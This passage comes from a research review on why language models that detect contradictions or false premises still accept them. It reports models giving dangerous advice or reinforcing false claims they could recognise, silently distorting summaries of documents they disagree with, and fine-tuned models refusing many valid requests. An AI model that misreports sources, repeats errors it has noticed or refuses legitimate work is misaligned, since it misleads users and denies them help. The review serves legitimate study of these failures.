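| Qwen2.5-14B | 87 | 83 | 22 | 77 (10 of 13) |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 100 | 24 | 91 (10 of 11) |

According to the automated labels, answers that acknowledged a conflict became more dangerous as the models grew, but so did answers overall, and the two columns stay within six points of each other. By this measure, the largest model gave worse advice in general, and mentioning a conflict made little difference.

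The rise in danger may come partly from a change of judge. In the main experiments, the researchers used the 7-billion-parameter judge for the 32-billion-parameter model and the 3-billion one for the smaller models, and the larger judge calls more answers dangerous. They also ran the two largest models at reduced numerical precision, 8-bit for the 14-billion model and 4-bit for the 32-billion one. An 8-bit version of Qwen2.5-7B behaved almost the same as the full version, but that check doesn't cover 4-bit precision. Human raters saw a much smaller rise in danger, from 18% to 24%. The 24% is hard to reconcile with the last column of their results. If 24% of the 25 conversations with the largest model ended in dangerous advice, that is six conversations, yet the paper counts ten among those with an acknowledgement alone.

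Yu and colleagues also measure the gap by subtracting the acknowledgement rate from the rate of dangerous advice. The result grows from 11 points in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 51 in the largest. But this subtraction doesn't measure coupling, because it ignores whether the acknowledgements and the dangerous advice occurred in the same conversations. Suppose a model acknowledges a contradiction in 50 of 100 conversations and gives dangerous advice in 50. The subtraction gives 0 whether the dangerous advice came in the same 50 conversations, in which case the model never acted on its doubts, or in the other 50, in which case it always did.

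The gap is the rate of dangerous advice minus the rate of acknowledgement, so it can disappear while the advice stays dangerous. When a prompt encouraged the 32-billion-parameter model to express uncertainty, it acknowledged contradictions 92% of the time and gave dangerous advice 87% of the time. Its gap fell from 51 points to −5, although dangerous advice fell by only 7 points. A better measure is the difference in dangerous advice between conversations with and without an acknowledgement. In the automated labels, dangerous advice was more common in conversations with an acknowledgement, by 15 points for the 14-billion-parameter model and 10 points for the 32-billion one. The judge tended to penalize any discussion of risk, which could also produce that pattern.

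*Hidden Commitment* (2026), which examines answers to questions about two contradictory documents, uses more suitable labels. A judge model decides whether an answer points out the contradiction and, separately, whether it still effectively picks one document. An answer can therefore be labeled as aware of the conflict but leaning to one side, or as aware and unresolved. Answers that break off early have their own category.

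### Prompts that ask for more doubt

Yu and colleagues compared five prompt strategies. The baseline added no advice. "Skeptical" warned that documents might contain errors. "Uncertainty-OK" told the model to express uncertainty when evidence conflicts, and to do so at the start of its answer. "Source-Aware" labelled each document with the turn in which it arrived and told the model to prefer recent ones. "Reconcile-First" told the model to identify contradictions and weigh the sources before answering. In each pair of numbers, the first is the percentage of conversations with an acknowledgement and the second is the percentage with dangerous advice, both from the automated labels.

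| Strategy | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 51 / 67 | 12 / 18 | 24 / 39 |
| Skeptical | 76 / 57 | 21 / 19 | 36 / 52 |
| Uncertainty-OK | 87 / 35 | 70 / 17 | 92 / 47 |
| Source-Aware | 91 / 64 | 60 / 16 | 64 / 55 |
| Reconcile-First | 99 / 50 | 97 / 57 | 88 / 47 |

Every prompt produced more acknowledgements, but the effect on danger varied by model. The researchers conclude that the models are aware but lack control. However, three prompts told the model to talk about contradictions or uncertainty, so the extra acknowledgements may only show that it followed instructions.

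The best result was for Uncertainty-OK with Qwen2.5-7B. The 14-billion-parameter judge's ratings also improved, from 45% to 28%. Human ratings fell from 15% to 8%, a difference of about two answers, given 25 per prompt. The improvement did not come from more refusals.

The other effects are less certain. In the automated judge's ratings, Reconcile-First tripled Mistral-7B's rate of dangerous advice, but in human ratings the rate barely changed (6% and 5%). Another table in the paper gives Mistral's baseline as 33% instead of 18%. If 33% is correct, three of the four prompts would have made its advice much safer.

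GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o gave dangerous advice in at most 0.5% of conversations under the baseline. With the Reconcile-First prompt, the rates measured by the judge rose to 39% for GPT-4o mini and 7% for GPT-4o. The paper cautions that this prompt may simply make the models discuss risk more, which gives the judge more to penalize.

### Signals inside the model

Yu and colleagues also trained a probe on Qwen2.5-7B's hidden states from the third turn of a conversation to predict whether the model's advice in the fourth would be dangerous. The probe used 200 conversations, half of them dangerous, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The probe was right 64.5% of the time at the best layer.

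They interpret this as information about danger that the model holds but doesn't use. But the probe was most accurate at the first layer, where the model has done little processing, and its accuracy fell in deeper layers. It may have picked up something simple, such as the topic, since some of the six scenarios could have produced more dangerous advice than others. It also learned to predict what happened later in the conversation, not whether a document was false, so its success wouldn't show that the model had detected the misleading evidence.

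A second analysis measured attention, the weights that determine how much each position in the text draws on earlier positions. In a sample of 100 conversations, dangerous answers drew two to four times as much as safe answers did on words such as "conflicting" from the previous turn. If the model had lost track of the contradiction, we would expect dangerous answers to draw less on these words. The contradiction apparently still affected the computation, but attention weights don't show what effect it had. Part of the result could again be due to the judge, because an answer that returns to the conflict will both attend to those words and discuss risks.

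The paper argues from these results that the failure most likely occurs when the model selects an action, not when it detects or represents the problem. It acknowledges that the evidence is only correlational.

### Doubt in written reasoning

Reasoning models write out a long series of steps before the final answer. Developers often train them with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, and usually reward correct final answers. The steps sometimes include a doubt that the final answer leaves out. Researchers have studied this mainly with questions that lack a necessary fact. Such questions are a simple form of unreliable input because they are worded as if they had an answer.

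In *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2025) gave models formulas with undefined variables and word problems from which they had removed a number. When asked the simplest such question, "What is the value of a?", DeepSeek-R1 spent several minutes on it and answered 2. The researchers used GPT-4o to check every step of the models' reasoning for doubt about whether the question could be solved. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model expressed such doubt at least once, and the percentage on which it identified the missing information in its answer and either declined to solve the problem or asked for that information.

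| Model | Doubted, formulas | Abstained, formulas | Doubted, word problems | Abstained, word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100 | 6 | 95.5 | 16.5 |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen2.5-32B | 100 | 42 | 83.3 | 24.6 |
| s1.1-32B | 100 | 18 | 100 | 16 |

DeepSeek-R1 must have doubted at least 79% of the word problems and then failed to abstain. The doubt on these problems first appeared early, between the second and fourth steps on average.

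These rates cover only defective questions, but word counts suggest that the models distinguished them from sound ones. DeepSeek-R1 used "perhaps", "maybe" or "might" about 45 times per defective word problem and about 4 times per sound one. Its responses to the defective problems were only 2.6 times as long, so length alone does not explain the difference.

Some of the doubt models express in their reasoning is little more than habit. For *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) collected 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, alongside answerable ones. They normally gave the judge only the final answer to score. When they included the reasoning, the judge found more uncertainty but also mistook more responses to answerable questions for abstentions, especially those from s1.1, a model whose developers had optimized it to write "Wait"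 and criticize its own work.

A model might also answer because it assumes the user wants a guess. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, addressed this by telling models to make no extra assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if a math problem lacked information. On their main set of unanswerable problems, five models of 7 to 14 billion parameters abstained only 17% to 54% of the time. Sometimes they invented the missing fact, such as a $9.99 handling charge. In other cases, often after recognizing the defect, they kept reasoning until they reached the 10,000-token limit, so they never gave a false answer.

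The researchers then interrupted the reasoning in the failed cases and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the cases that had run to the limit, the model could abstain correctly. It could also often explain what was wrong with the problem. The explanations are weaker evidence of detection, because asking the model why a problem is unanswerable already tells it that the problem has a defect.

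The interruptions also showed that the models' doubt was weaker when they failed to abstain than when they eventually abstained. They said "I don't know" at fewer of the stopping points and gave those words a lower probability. So their behavior may have depended on their doubt after all, but with too high a threshold for abstaining.

Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) found the same early recognition in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*. They warned seven models that information might be missing and told them to abstain and stop as soon as possible if it was. On questions that called for abstention, the models needed at most about the first quarter of their reasoning to identify what was missing. Yet they abstained less reliably than the 83 people in a comparison study. The people had an easier task, since they saw examples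 of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", while the models had to write their own responses.

### What training for correct answers does

Reasoning training seems to be part of the cause. Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. Letting the reasoning model s1.1 reason for longer made its answers to solvable problems more accurate but did not improve its abstention, and on one dataset made it worse. Tsvilodub and colleagues also found a larger gap between answering and abstaining in reasoning models than in their ordinary counterparts.

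In a more controlled comparison, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (*Ask, Condition or Abstain*, 2026) trained Qwen3-8B with reinforcement learning on solvable problems only, rewarding correct answers. Its accuracy on a standard set of school math problems rose from 84% to 94%, but its score on problems with missing premises fell from 22.8 to 8.7. For Qwen3-14B, the score on problems with missing premises fell from 29.2 to 5.3. This training never rewards a model for declining to answer, so nothing in it preserves that behavior. The scores measure only the responses, so the training may have weakened the models' ability to notice missing information, their tendency to act on what they notice, or both.

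Tong and colleagues also separate responses that other studies group together. A model can silently invent the missing fact, state an assumption and answer, decline, give a formula with the unknown left as a variable, or ask for the fact. Stating the assumption is less useful than asking, but it warns the user and shows that the model has partly acted on its doubt. Fan and colleagues would count an answer based on a stated assumption as a failure to abstain unless the model also declined or asked for the missing fact.

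OpenAI's reasoning model o1 abstained on 56% of the word problems in the tests by Fan and colleagues, slightly more than any of the five non-reasoning models. But fine-tuning a non-reasoning 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on just 50 of DeepSeek-R1's responses to defective formulas made it write much longer responses and abstain less. Training one model on another's output can therefore pass on the tendency to keep reasoning despite defective input.

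### Newer models

Later models differ greatly in how they handle defective questions. BullshitBench has 100 questions that sound professional but make no sense, according to Arena, a platform for comparing AI models. The Decoder (2026) quotes one about how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention. Three judge models classify each response as clear pushback, partial recognition or acceptance. Partial recognition is the closest to voicing doubt and proceeding, because the response flags some problems but still works within the question's premise.

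Clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91% across the 88 model configurations that Arena lists. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the highest rate, Qwen 3.5 reached 78%, GPT-5.4 48% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37%. Turning on reasoning lowered the rate for several model families. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.5 scored about 45%, no better than GPT-5.4, and GPT-5.5 Pro only about 35%.

petergpt's *BullshitBench v2* lists 34 clear pushbacks and 39 partial challenges for the chat version of GPT-5.5, so the model raised an objection and carried on more often than it rejected the question. Some of the partial challenges may have been sensible attempts to rescue a badly worded question. All 100 questions are nonsense, so the benchmark also can't rule out that high-scoring models are cautious about every question.

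Even a recent model may rarely decline to answer if it isn't warned that some questions have no answer. *Jev in Medicine* (2026) gave GPT-6 Sol multiple-choice medical questions without such a warning. For 162 of them, the correct option was "I don't know or cannot answer". The model chose it on 8.6% of those questions with reasoning and 4.3% without, although it got 94.6% of the answerable questions right with reasoning. In earlier tests that the paper cites, a warning raised GPT-4o's rate of declining from 3.7% to between 44% and 52%. The choice of option alone can't show whether the warning lowered GPT-4o's criterion for declining or prompted it to look for defects it would otherwise have missed.

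## Experiments that put the same false claim in a question and in a task

Researchers can check that a model corrects a false claim when asked about it, then put the same claim in a request for something else, such as a summary or a letter. If the model corrects the claim only when asked about it, a lack of knowledge can't explain why it didn't correct the claim in the other request. But it may not have noticed the error there, just as people miss the error in the Moses illusion, so the different responses don't establish a monitoring-control gap.

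### Adding instructions to a false request

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 300 requests, each with a false premise, and reviewed them all by hand. One is a request for the key features of Tesla's Model S at its launch in 2008, although the car launched in 2012. Others credit an achievement to the wrong person, or refer to events that never happened or software versions that don't exist.

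In the isolated condition, a model received only this request. In the contextualized condition, the researchers added background about the user, output requirements (such as LaTeX format or a 50-word limit) and a "scope instruction", such as "no disclaimers needed". When DeepSeek-V3.2 received the Tesla request alone, it replied that the car reached customers in 2012. When the user also mentioned a literature review and asked for formal prose in LaTeX with nothing beyond the outline, the model described the car's public debut in 2008.

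The isolated prompt was already a request to write something, so the comparison measures the effect of the added instructions, not the effect of turning a question into a task.

Chen and colleagues tried up to ten contextualized prompts per premise. They counted a correction as suppressed if the model had corrected the premise in isolation but fully accepted it in response to at least one of these prompts. The eight models suppressed between 19% and 90% of their corrections. In a separate test, six of the models received one contextualized prompt per premise. The table gives percentages.

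| Model | Corrected in isolation | Of these, accepted in at least one of ten prompts | Accepted with a single prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3 | 89.6 | 30.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0 | 82.9 | 58.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0 | 81.2 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3 | 47.4 | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0 | 46.0 | not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0 | 31.0 | 4.0 |
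| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7 | 19.3 | 4.3 |

The isolated request gave a model one chance to accept each premise, while the contextualized version gave it ten, which makes a large difference for the more careful models. If each prompt independently had a 4% chance of getting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to accept a premise, ten prompts would succeed at least once for about 34% of premises, close to the reported 31%. But four of the models accepted between 30% and 60% of the premises even with a single contextualized prompt, compared with 5% or less with the isolated request.

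### Instructions to leave out comments

Chen and colleagues also added the elements of the task prompt one at a time. Background about the user, such as that they were writing a thesis, raised acceptance of the false premise by only 0.4 percentage points on average. A length limit raised it by 8.9 points, a mild scope instruction by 10.1, and all the elements together by 32.6. In a further test of four models, two accepted more premises with a limit of 3,000 words than with a limit of 50, and the other two accepted fewer, so the length limit didn't work by leaving too little room for a correction.

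The models usually commented on the false premise less often when the prompt discouraged comment more plainly. When the prompt told them to state the claim as fact without caveats or disclaimers, the four models accepted between 55% and 97% of the premises, compared with 10% to 26% when it had a length limit but no scope instruction. But acceptance fell when the prompt also told the models to ignore safety guidelines and not to question the premise. The researchers suggest that this wording triggered trained refusals.

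These models were partly following an instruction to leave out disclaimers, which weakens the conclusion that routine tasks in themselves suppress correction. Leaving out the correction can still do harm, because someone who asks for no disclaimers usually wants to avoid padding and would still want to know that a date in their thesis is wrong.

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) avoids this problem because its prompts never discourage comment. It took false statements from multiple-choice exams and put them to seven models in five languages. One prompt asked whether the statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or study resources related to it, or a professor asked for academic papers. The models pushed back in 65.3% of their responses to the students and professors. Most pushed back less often than when asked directly, although the rate barely differed for the two Qwen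 3.5 models. The models also challenged a statement less often when the user attributed it to a textbook than to a friend.

So the gap doesn't depend on an instruction to stay silent. Still, a student can use search terms on a topic whether or not the statement is true, and may find the error while searching. A model has less reason to interrupt here than when it is writing the false date into the user's thesis.

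In the same study, typically fewer than half of the responses that objected to a false statement said outright that it was wrong, and 29.4% of all responses to students and professors mixed objection with praise or agreement. In an experiment with 300 people, English speakers who read only indirect objections rated the false statements as inaccurate 28.7% of the time, compared with 46.7% for those who read an explicit refutation. German speakers gave similar ratings, but among Chinese speakers, only responses that began with agreement and then objected indirectly had a significant corrective effect. A model can therefore notice and mention an error without convincing the reader that the claim is false.

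Many of the models knew enough to push back on more of the false claims. When the researchers started each response with "Wait a minute", the models pushed back more often, and in English some did so as often as when they were asked about the claim directly. In some cases, the models also objected to more true statements.

### What the internal measurements show

Chen and colleagues argue that the models register the error internally and that the added instructions suppress the correction only when the model selects its response. They tested this on the 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected in isolation but accepted in context.

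They first compared the hidden states at the words of the false request. The cosine similarity between the two conditions, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was above 0.99 at every layer. They then measured how improbable these words were under the model's predictions (perplexity) and how spread out those predictions were (entropy). Across the 134 premises, the correlation between the two conditions was 0.96 for perplexity and 0.90 for entropy. The researchers conclude that the false content was equally unexpected under the model's predictions in both conditions, and that the model had therefore registered the error.

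But these measurements would probably have looked much the same whatever the model had detected. Qwen3.5-9B processes text from left to right, so the hidden state at a word depends only on that word and the ones before it. In the published examples, the output specification and the scope instruction come after the false claim, so they can't have changed how the model encoded the claim or how surprising its words were. Only the background sentence came earlier, and it had almost no effect on behavior.

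Surprise is also different from recognizing that something is false, because a true but obscure date can be unexpected and a common misconception may not be. The researchers could have compared each request with a true version, such as one giving 2012 as the launch year, or trained a probe to separate true claims from false ones, as other studies of internal signals have done, but they report neither.

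The near-identical encoding does support the weaker conclusion that the model had the information it needed to correct the claim both times. It produced a correction from these hidden states when it saw the claim in isolation, and it had almost the same ones available when it accepted the claim. But the model may work out that a claim is false only at a later position, such as the start of its reply, where the added instructions can affect its processing.

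Chen and colleagues then examined attention from the last position of the prompt, where the model starts to form its response. Attention to the false request was only about 0.6 times as high in context as in isolation in the early layers, but 2 to 2.3 times as high in the later layers. The hidden states of the two conditions were most clearly separated in the middle layers. They infer that the added instructions draw attention away from the claim early on, that the model then settles on complying, and that attention returns to the claim too late to change the response.

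This account is possible, but in these data every correction came from a bare request and every acceptance from a longer one. The hidden states may have separated because only one of the prompts mentioned LaTeX. Qwen3.5-9B corrected another 157 premises in isolation and never fully accepted them in context. Comparing those with the 134 would show how correction differs from acceptance when both prompts contain added instructions.

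The measure itself may also cause part of the late rise in attention. It divides the average attention on the request's tokens by the average over all tokens, so the result can't exceed 1.5 when the request makes up 20 of 30 tokens but can reach 3 when it makes up 20 of 60.

### Steering the model back to correction

The researchers tried two repairs that need no retraining. Correction Direction Steering uses 30 additional pairs of prompts, each with the same false premise in isolation and in context. At a chosen layer, it averages the difference between the hidden states at the last position of the two prompts:

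d = (1/n) Σ [h(isolated) − h(contextualized)],

where n is the number of pairs. While the model writes its reply, the method scales this direction to a length of 1, multiplies it by a strength α and adds it to the current hidden state. With α = 10 at layer 11, Qwen3.5-9B's correction rate on the 134 premises rose from 0% to 58.2%. A plain instruction to check facts raised it to only 20.5%.

The starting rate is 0% because the researchers selected premises that the model accepted. On a subset of 20, steering with the learned direction produced corrections 50% of the time, compared with 10% for a random direction of the same strength, so the learned direction did more than disturb the model. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering raised the correction rate on the same prompts from 39.6% to 53.7%.

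The steering that produced the gain on Qwen3.5-9B also lowered the model's accuracy on a sample of MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult exam questions, from 77.6% to 61.0%. Chen and colleagues report no test on requests with true premises, so the steered model may have become quicker to dispute any premise, true or false. The steering direction also includes every other difference between a bare request and a long one, so adding it may have made the model behave partly as if the user had never asked it to leave out comments.

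The other repair, Dynamic Payload Amplification, needs no example pairs. It finds the part of the prompt that receives much more attention in late layers than in early ones, usually the false request. It then averages the hidden states there and adds the result to the state from which the model writes. This raised the correction rate to 32.8% on Qwen3.5-9B and 50.0% on Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen corrected 43.0% of premises with a wrong detail about something real, but only 14.5% of premises about events that never happened.

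Qwen's MMLU-Pro accuracy rose to 86.7% with this method. That figure excludes answers that reached the length limit, so some of the rise may come from a change in which questions were scored.

The scoring also rewarded some corrections that the model had no basis for. One premise concerns a 2026 lecture by Elon Musk at Tsinghua University. The steered model said the lecture did not occur, and the paper presents this as a success. A model can't know what happened after its training data end, so it would have been more accurate to say that it had no record of the lecture.

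### A missing price and an invented one

*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026) uses premises that the text doesn't support, rather than false ones. In one math problem, Jones has 14 items, and the text gives no price. When asked "Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?", a model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise was instead that Jones sells each item for $3, the model multiplied 14 by 3 and answered $42. Neither premise appears in the problem, but only the price can be used in a calculation.

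Madiraju independently varied whether the premise was usable and whether it was about a person in the problem or someone the problem never mentions. Each of the four combinations had 150 items. A response counted as flagged if it said the question couldn't be answered from the information given, and as answered if it gave an answer anyway. The table gives percentages.

| Model | Person in the problem? | Flagged, useless premise | Flagged, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
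|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-E2B | Yes | 85.3 | 55.3 | 36.7 | 54.7 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | No | 86.7 | 64.0 | 29.3 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Yes | 67.3 | 47.3 | 46.7 | 75.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | No | 69.3 | 55.3 | 28.0 | 65.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Yes | 88.7 | 74.0 | 18.7 | 40.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | No | 90.7 | 79.3 | 18.7 | 28.0 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Yes | 90.7 | 78.7 | 23.3 | 48.7 |
| Gemma-4-26B | No | 92.0 | 84.0 | 23.3 | 38.7 |

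Making the premise usable lowered flagging by 8 to 30 percentage points and raised answering by 9 to 37. The drop in flagging was smaller in the larger model of each family. Madiraju concludes that models are more reliable at checking whether they have enough to proceed than at checking whether the material has any support.

In seven of the eight rows, however, the models flagged most of the usable premises. Some of these responses also gave an answer. For Gemma-4-26B with a usable premise about a person in the problem, the flagging and answering rates add up to 127.4%, so at least 27.4% of responses flagged the premise and also answered the problem. The most useful response may be to point out that the text doesn't give the price, then add that the total would be $42 at $3 each.

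Madiraju concedes that a model that computes $42 may be reasoning conditionally. The user said "given that", the prompt contained no instruction to reject premises from outside the problem, and people normally accept what a questioner stipulates. The result is also weak evidence of a monitoring-control gap because the model hadn't yet seen an invented price when it said that there was no financial information, so it had detected that a price was missing but had not judged an invented one to be unsupported.

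Some of the other results are harder to explain as conditional reasoning. When Madiraju repeated the test with reading passages, models sometimes falsely claimed that the passage stated the invented premise. A model can accept a premise for the sake of argument without making that claim. In another test, Gemma-4-E2B received a chain of reasoning with one intermediate number either deleted or replaced by a wrong one. When the change was in a late step, it recovered the right answer 97.9% of the time after a deletion but only 34.5% after a replacement. It could have checked the wrong number against the problem, but it flagged such numbers only 34% of the time, so it may often have failed to notice them.

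The pattern does not hold for every model. Using the reading passages, Madiraju compared asking about a missing fact with asserting one. Gemma-4-E2B flagged 94.7% of the questions but only 52.7% of the assertions. Qwen2.5-3B flagged 98% of the questions and 100% of the assertions, and Qwen2.5-7B flagged 94% and 96.7%. Madiraju considers the Qwen results uninformative because the rates were already near the maximum. But rates that high still had room for the predicted decrease, and neither Qwen model showed one.

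Asking a model to check its input does not guarantee that it will. When four models judged whether a worked solution followed, three flagged solutions with an invented supporting fact between 0.7% and 21.3% of the time, and the fourth, Gemma-4-26B, flagged them 29.3% of the time. With another prompt, Gemma-4-E2B had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 60.8% to 39.2%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%.

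### Facts that the models already knew

In *When helpfulness backfires*, Shan Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) chose 50 drugs whose brand and generic names the models could match almost perfectly, according to the group's earlier work. They then asked five models to write a persuasive message saying that the brand-name drug had new side effects and that people should take the generic instead. The premise is false because the two are the same drug, as with Tylenol and acetaminophen. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini complied with all 50 requests, and Llama3-8B with 47. Llama3-70B rejected the most, 21.

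When the researchers then told the models that they could reject the request, GPT-4o rejected 31 of the 50 requests and GPT-4 rejected 32. When the researchers also told them to recall how the two names were related, both models rejected 47 and gave the right reason. Permission may have made the models more willing to refuse, and the reminder may have brought the relevant fact to mind, so the original failure could have involved both control and monitoring. The two effects are hard to separate because each hint also suggests that something is wrong with the request. With both hints, Llama3-8B mostly began to refuse without giving the correct explanation, so it may only have become more cautious.

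Shan Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o mini and Llama3-8B on 300 examples of such requests with suitable rejections. On cancer drugs not in the training data, GPT-4o mini's rejection rate rose from 12% to 100%, and it gave the correct reason 79% of the time. Llama3-8B's rate rose from 30% to 99%, and it gave the correct reason 70% of the time. The improvement carried over to requests about singers, writers and places with two names.

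On 20 valid requests, such as messages about real drug recalls, the trained GPT-4o mini complied with only 15 and the trained Llama3-8B with 12. The paper says that the training did not lead to over-rejection, but refusing a quarter or more of valid requests is a substantial drawback, though the sample is small. The original requests also aren't strictly contradictory. A brand-name product can have different inactive ingredients from the generic, or come from a contaminated batch, so a model can't dismiss every warning about one version just because both contain the same drug.

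In *How to Protect Yourself from 5G Radiation?*, Guo, Xu and Ritter (2025) collected false claims from chatbot conversations and social media, and had GPT-4 write further queries around them. Some queries are questions about whether the claim is true. Others state it as fact, include it in a personal story, support it with plausible context or presuppose it, as in a question about how far to live from a 5G tower to avoid radiation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each response from 1 (reinforces the claim) to 5 (fully corrects it).

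When a query assumed a false claim, Llama-3.1-70B reinforced the claim in 57% of its responses, GPT-4 in 37.3%, and the reasoning model o1 in 25.8%. The models had the most trouble with claims that a query simply took for granted.

Llama-3.1-70B could often recognize that these claims were false. It correctly answered 81.8% of multiple-choice questions about whether a claim was true. Half of those questions concerned true claims, so even if all its errors were on the false ones, it would have misjudged only 36% of them. If the queries were spread evenly over the claims, at least about a fifth of its responses must therefore have reinforced a claim that it could identify as false.

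But the models' knowledge did affect how they handled false premises. Guo and colleagues measured three models' uncertainty on the multiple-choice questions and found that they handled a false premise worse when they were less certain about the claim, with correlations between −0.47 and −0.55. For false claims that first appeared in 2025, mostly after the models' training data ended, most models reinforced the claim in more than 70% of cases. They rarely suggested checking it, though they could have done so without knowing the answer.

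The researchers also had each model first classify whether a query contained misinformation. When the model flagged a query, they added a warning to the instructions for its response, similar to the reminder that Kanaan and colleagues gave models about their own ratings. The warning improved GPT-4's results by 13.4%, and giving the model summarized search results improved them by 15.7%. Both methods performed reasonably well on queries with true premises, but more than half of all responses to the false premises still scored 1 or 2.

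### When going along with a premise is right

Sometimes a model should accept a premise without challenging it. Larson, in *Premises, Problems, and the Conversational Blind Spot of Language Models*, distinguishes between asking whether to accept X and assuming X to ask what follows. If a physician says that a biopsy confirmed a skin cancer, the useful next step is to discuss treatment, not to ask whether the biopsy took place. Larson complains that models often reopen such settled questions, but gives no data on how often. Reopening them does the same harm as blanket caution.

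The right response can also depend on small details of the question. In *Cancer-Myth*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025) collected common myths about cancer and had language models write patient questions that assumed these myths were true. In one question, a patient has heard that their bladder cancer requires immediate surgery and asks how to recover faster. A good answer mentions that there are effective treatments without surgery. But the physicians who reviewed the questions removed some in which the patient was already undergoing surgery that their doctors had decided on. The same correction would be true in those cases but would no longer help with what the patient had asked.

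A user may also want to know what a source says, whether or not it is right. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarize pairs of documents that differed only in their central claim. One document made a claim that the model agreed with, and the other contradicted that claim. Every model summarized the contradicting document less faithfully, by 3.8 to 32.3 percentage points. Some softened the claim, some refused, and some reported the opposite of what the document said without telling the reader.

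A silent change of this kind is a form of control, since the model's disagreement affects what it writes, but it misinforms the reader about the source. Zixuan Chen and colleagues classified a response that silently fixed or left out a false detail as a weak form of correction. That classification makes sense when the user wants an accurate text about the Model S, but a silent change would be a failure in a summary of a document that gives the wrong date.

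Zahraei and colleagues count a summary as faithful if it reports the claim accurately and adds a separate disclaimer. A model can therefore do the task and still warn the reader about a doubtful claim, provided the prompt allows added comments. When they told models to add no knowledge, opinion or judgment of their own, Gemma-3 12B omitted many of its disclaimers, and its faithfulness on one group of sensitive topics fell by 26.3 points.

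A researcher could test whether a model can distinguish between different uses of a false claim by putting the same claim into several requests. The user might ask the model to suppose that the claim is true, to summarize a document that makes it, or to write a factual report that takes it for granted. A model that recognizes the error and uses that knowledge well should reason from the claim in the first case, report it accurately in the second, and correct it in the third.

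## What measuring and altering internal activity shows

When a model corrects a false claim in one request and accepts it in another, its answers can't show whether it detected the error the second time. Researchers with access to the model's weights usually use a probe to look for signs of detection in its internal activity, then remove or strengthen the signal the probe finds. In several such experiments, the probe was nearly perfectly accurate, but altering the signal had little effect on the model's answers. The most obvious explanation is that the model detected the problem but didn't act on it, though other explanations often fit the same results.

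### Why a model may not use a readable signal

In its last step, a language model gives each possible next token a score w·h, where h is the final hidden state and w is a stored vector for that token. Let r be the vector for a word that starts a refusal minus the vector for a word that starts an answer. The model's preference for refusing is then r·h. Suppose the model marks an invented name by adding s units of a direction d, which has length 1, to the hidden state. Its preference for refusing changes by

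s(r·d) = s|r| cos θ,

where θ is the angle between d and r. If they are perpendicular, cos θ is 0 and the mark has no direct effect on the choice, however large s is. A probe can still read the mark perfectly, because it only has to measure h along d.

This calculation covers only the last step. If the model adds the mark in an earlier layer, a later layer can read it and write something else along r. A right angle therefore rules out a direct effect but not an indirect one.

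Karim, Sheaib and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Deficits in Language Models*, distinguish the information about the correct answer in the hidden state from the part that the model's output uses, which can be much smaller. In one test, a prompt assigned a word to each of two keys, added filler text, and asked for the first word. When Qwen2.5-3B gave a wrong word, a probe identified the right one 74% of the time, compared with 2% for guessing among all the candidate words. But each prompt contained only two of those words, so a probe that only detected which words were present could reach 50%. It could do better by also learning to avoid the word the model was about to give.

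A probe can identify the right answer in every case a model gets wrong, even though the model did use the information. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) gives an example in which the right answer is A or B and the model always gives A a score of 0. It gives B a score of −2 when A is right and −1 when B is right, so it always chooses A. Whenever that choice is wrong, a probe of the hidden state can identify B as the answer. The model's score for B is also higher in these cases, but not by enough to change its choice. Adding 1.5 to B's score every time would make the model right in all cases, so its problem is a badly placed response criterion.

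Ravulapalli and Chadha looked for a real case of lost information by comparing two classifiers on 193 errors by a small model, Pythia-1.4B. The classifier that read the final hidden state picked the right answer 14% of the time, compared with 18% for the one that read only the model's scores for the candidate answers. The hidden state gave no detectable advantage, but the test was weak because both results were close to guessing among the six answers in the prompt.

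Altering a model's internal activity can change its output even when attempts to read the answer from that activity fail. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) cites a study by Nadaf in which adding a vector changed a model's output in 5 of 72 combinations of task and model where three methods of reading the answer had all failed. A failed probe therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

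### Invented names and the direction of refusal

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, measured the angle between two directions in a model's internal activity, one for detecting a problem and one for acting on it. They asked the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2-2B 50 questions about invented things, such as the capital of Norlandia, and 50 about real ones. The model made up answers to about 70% of the questions about invented things. Yet from the fifth layer on, a probe of its internal activity separated the two kinds of question perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00.

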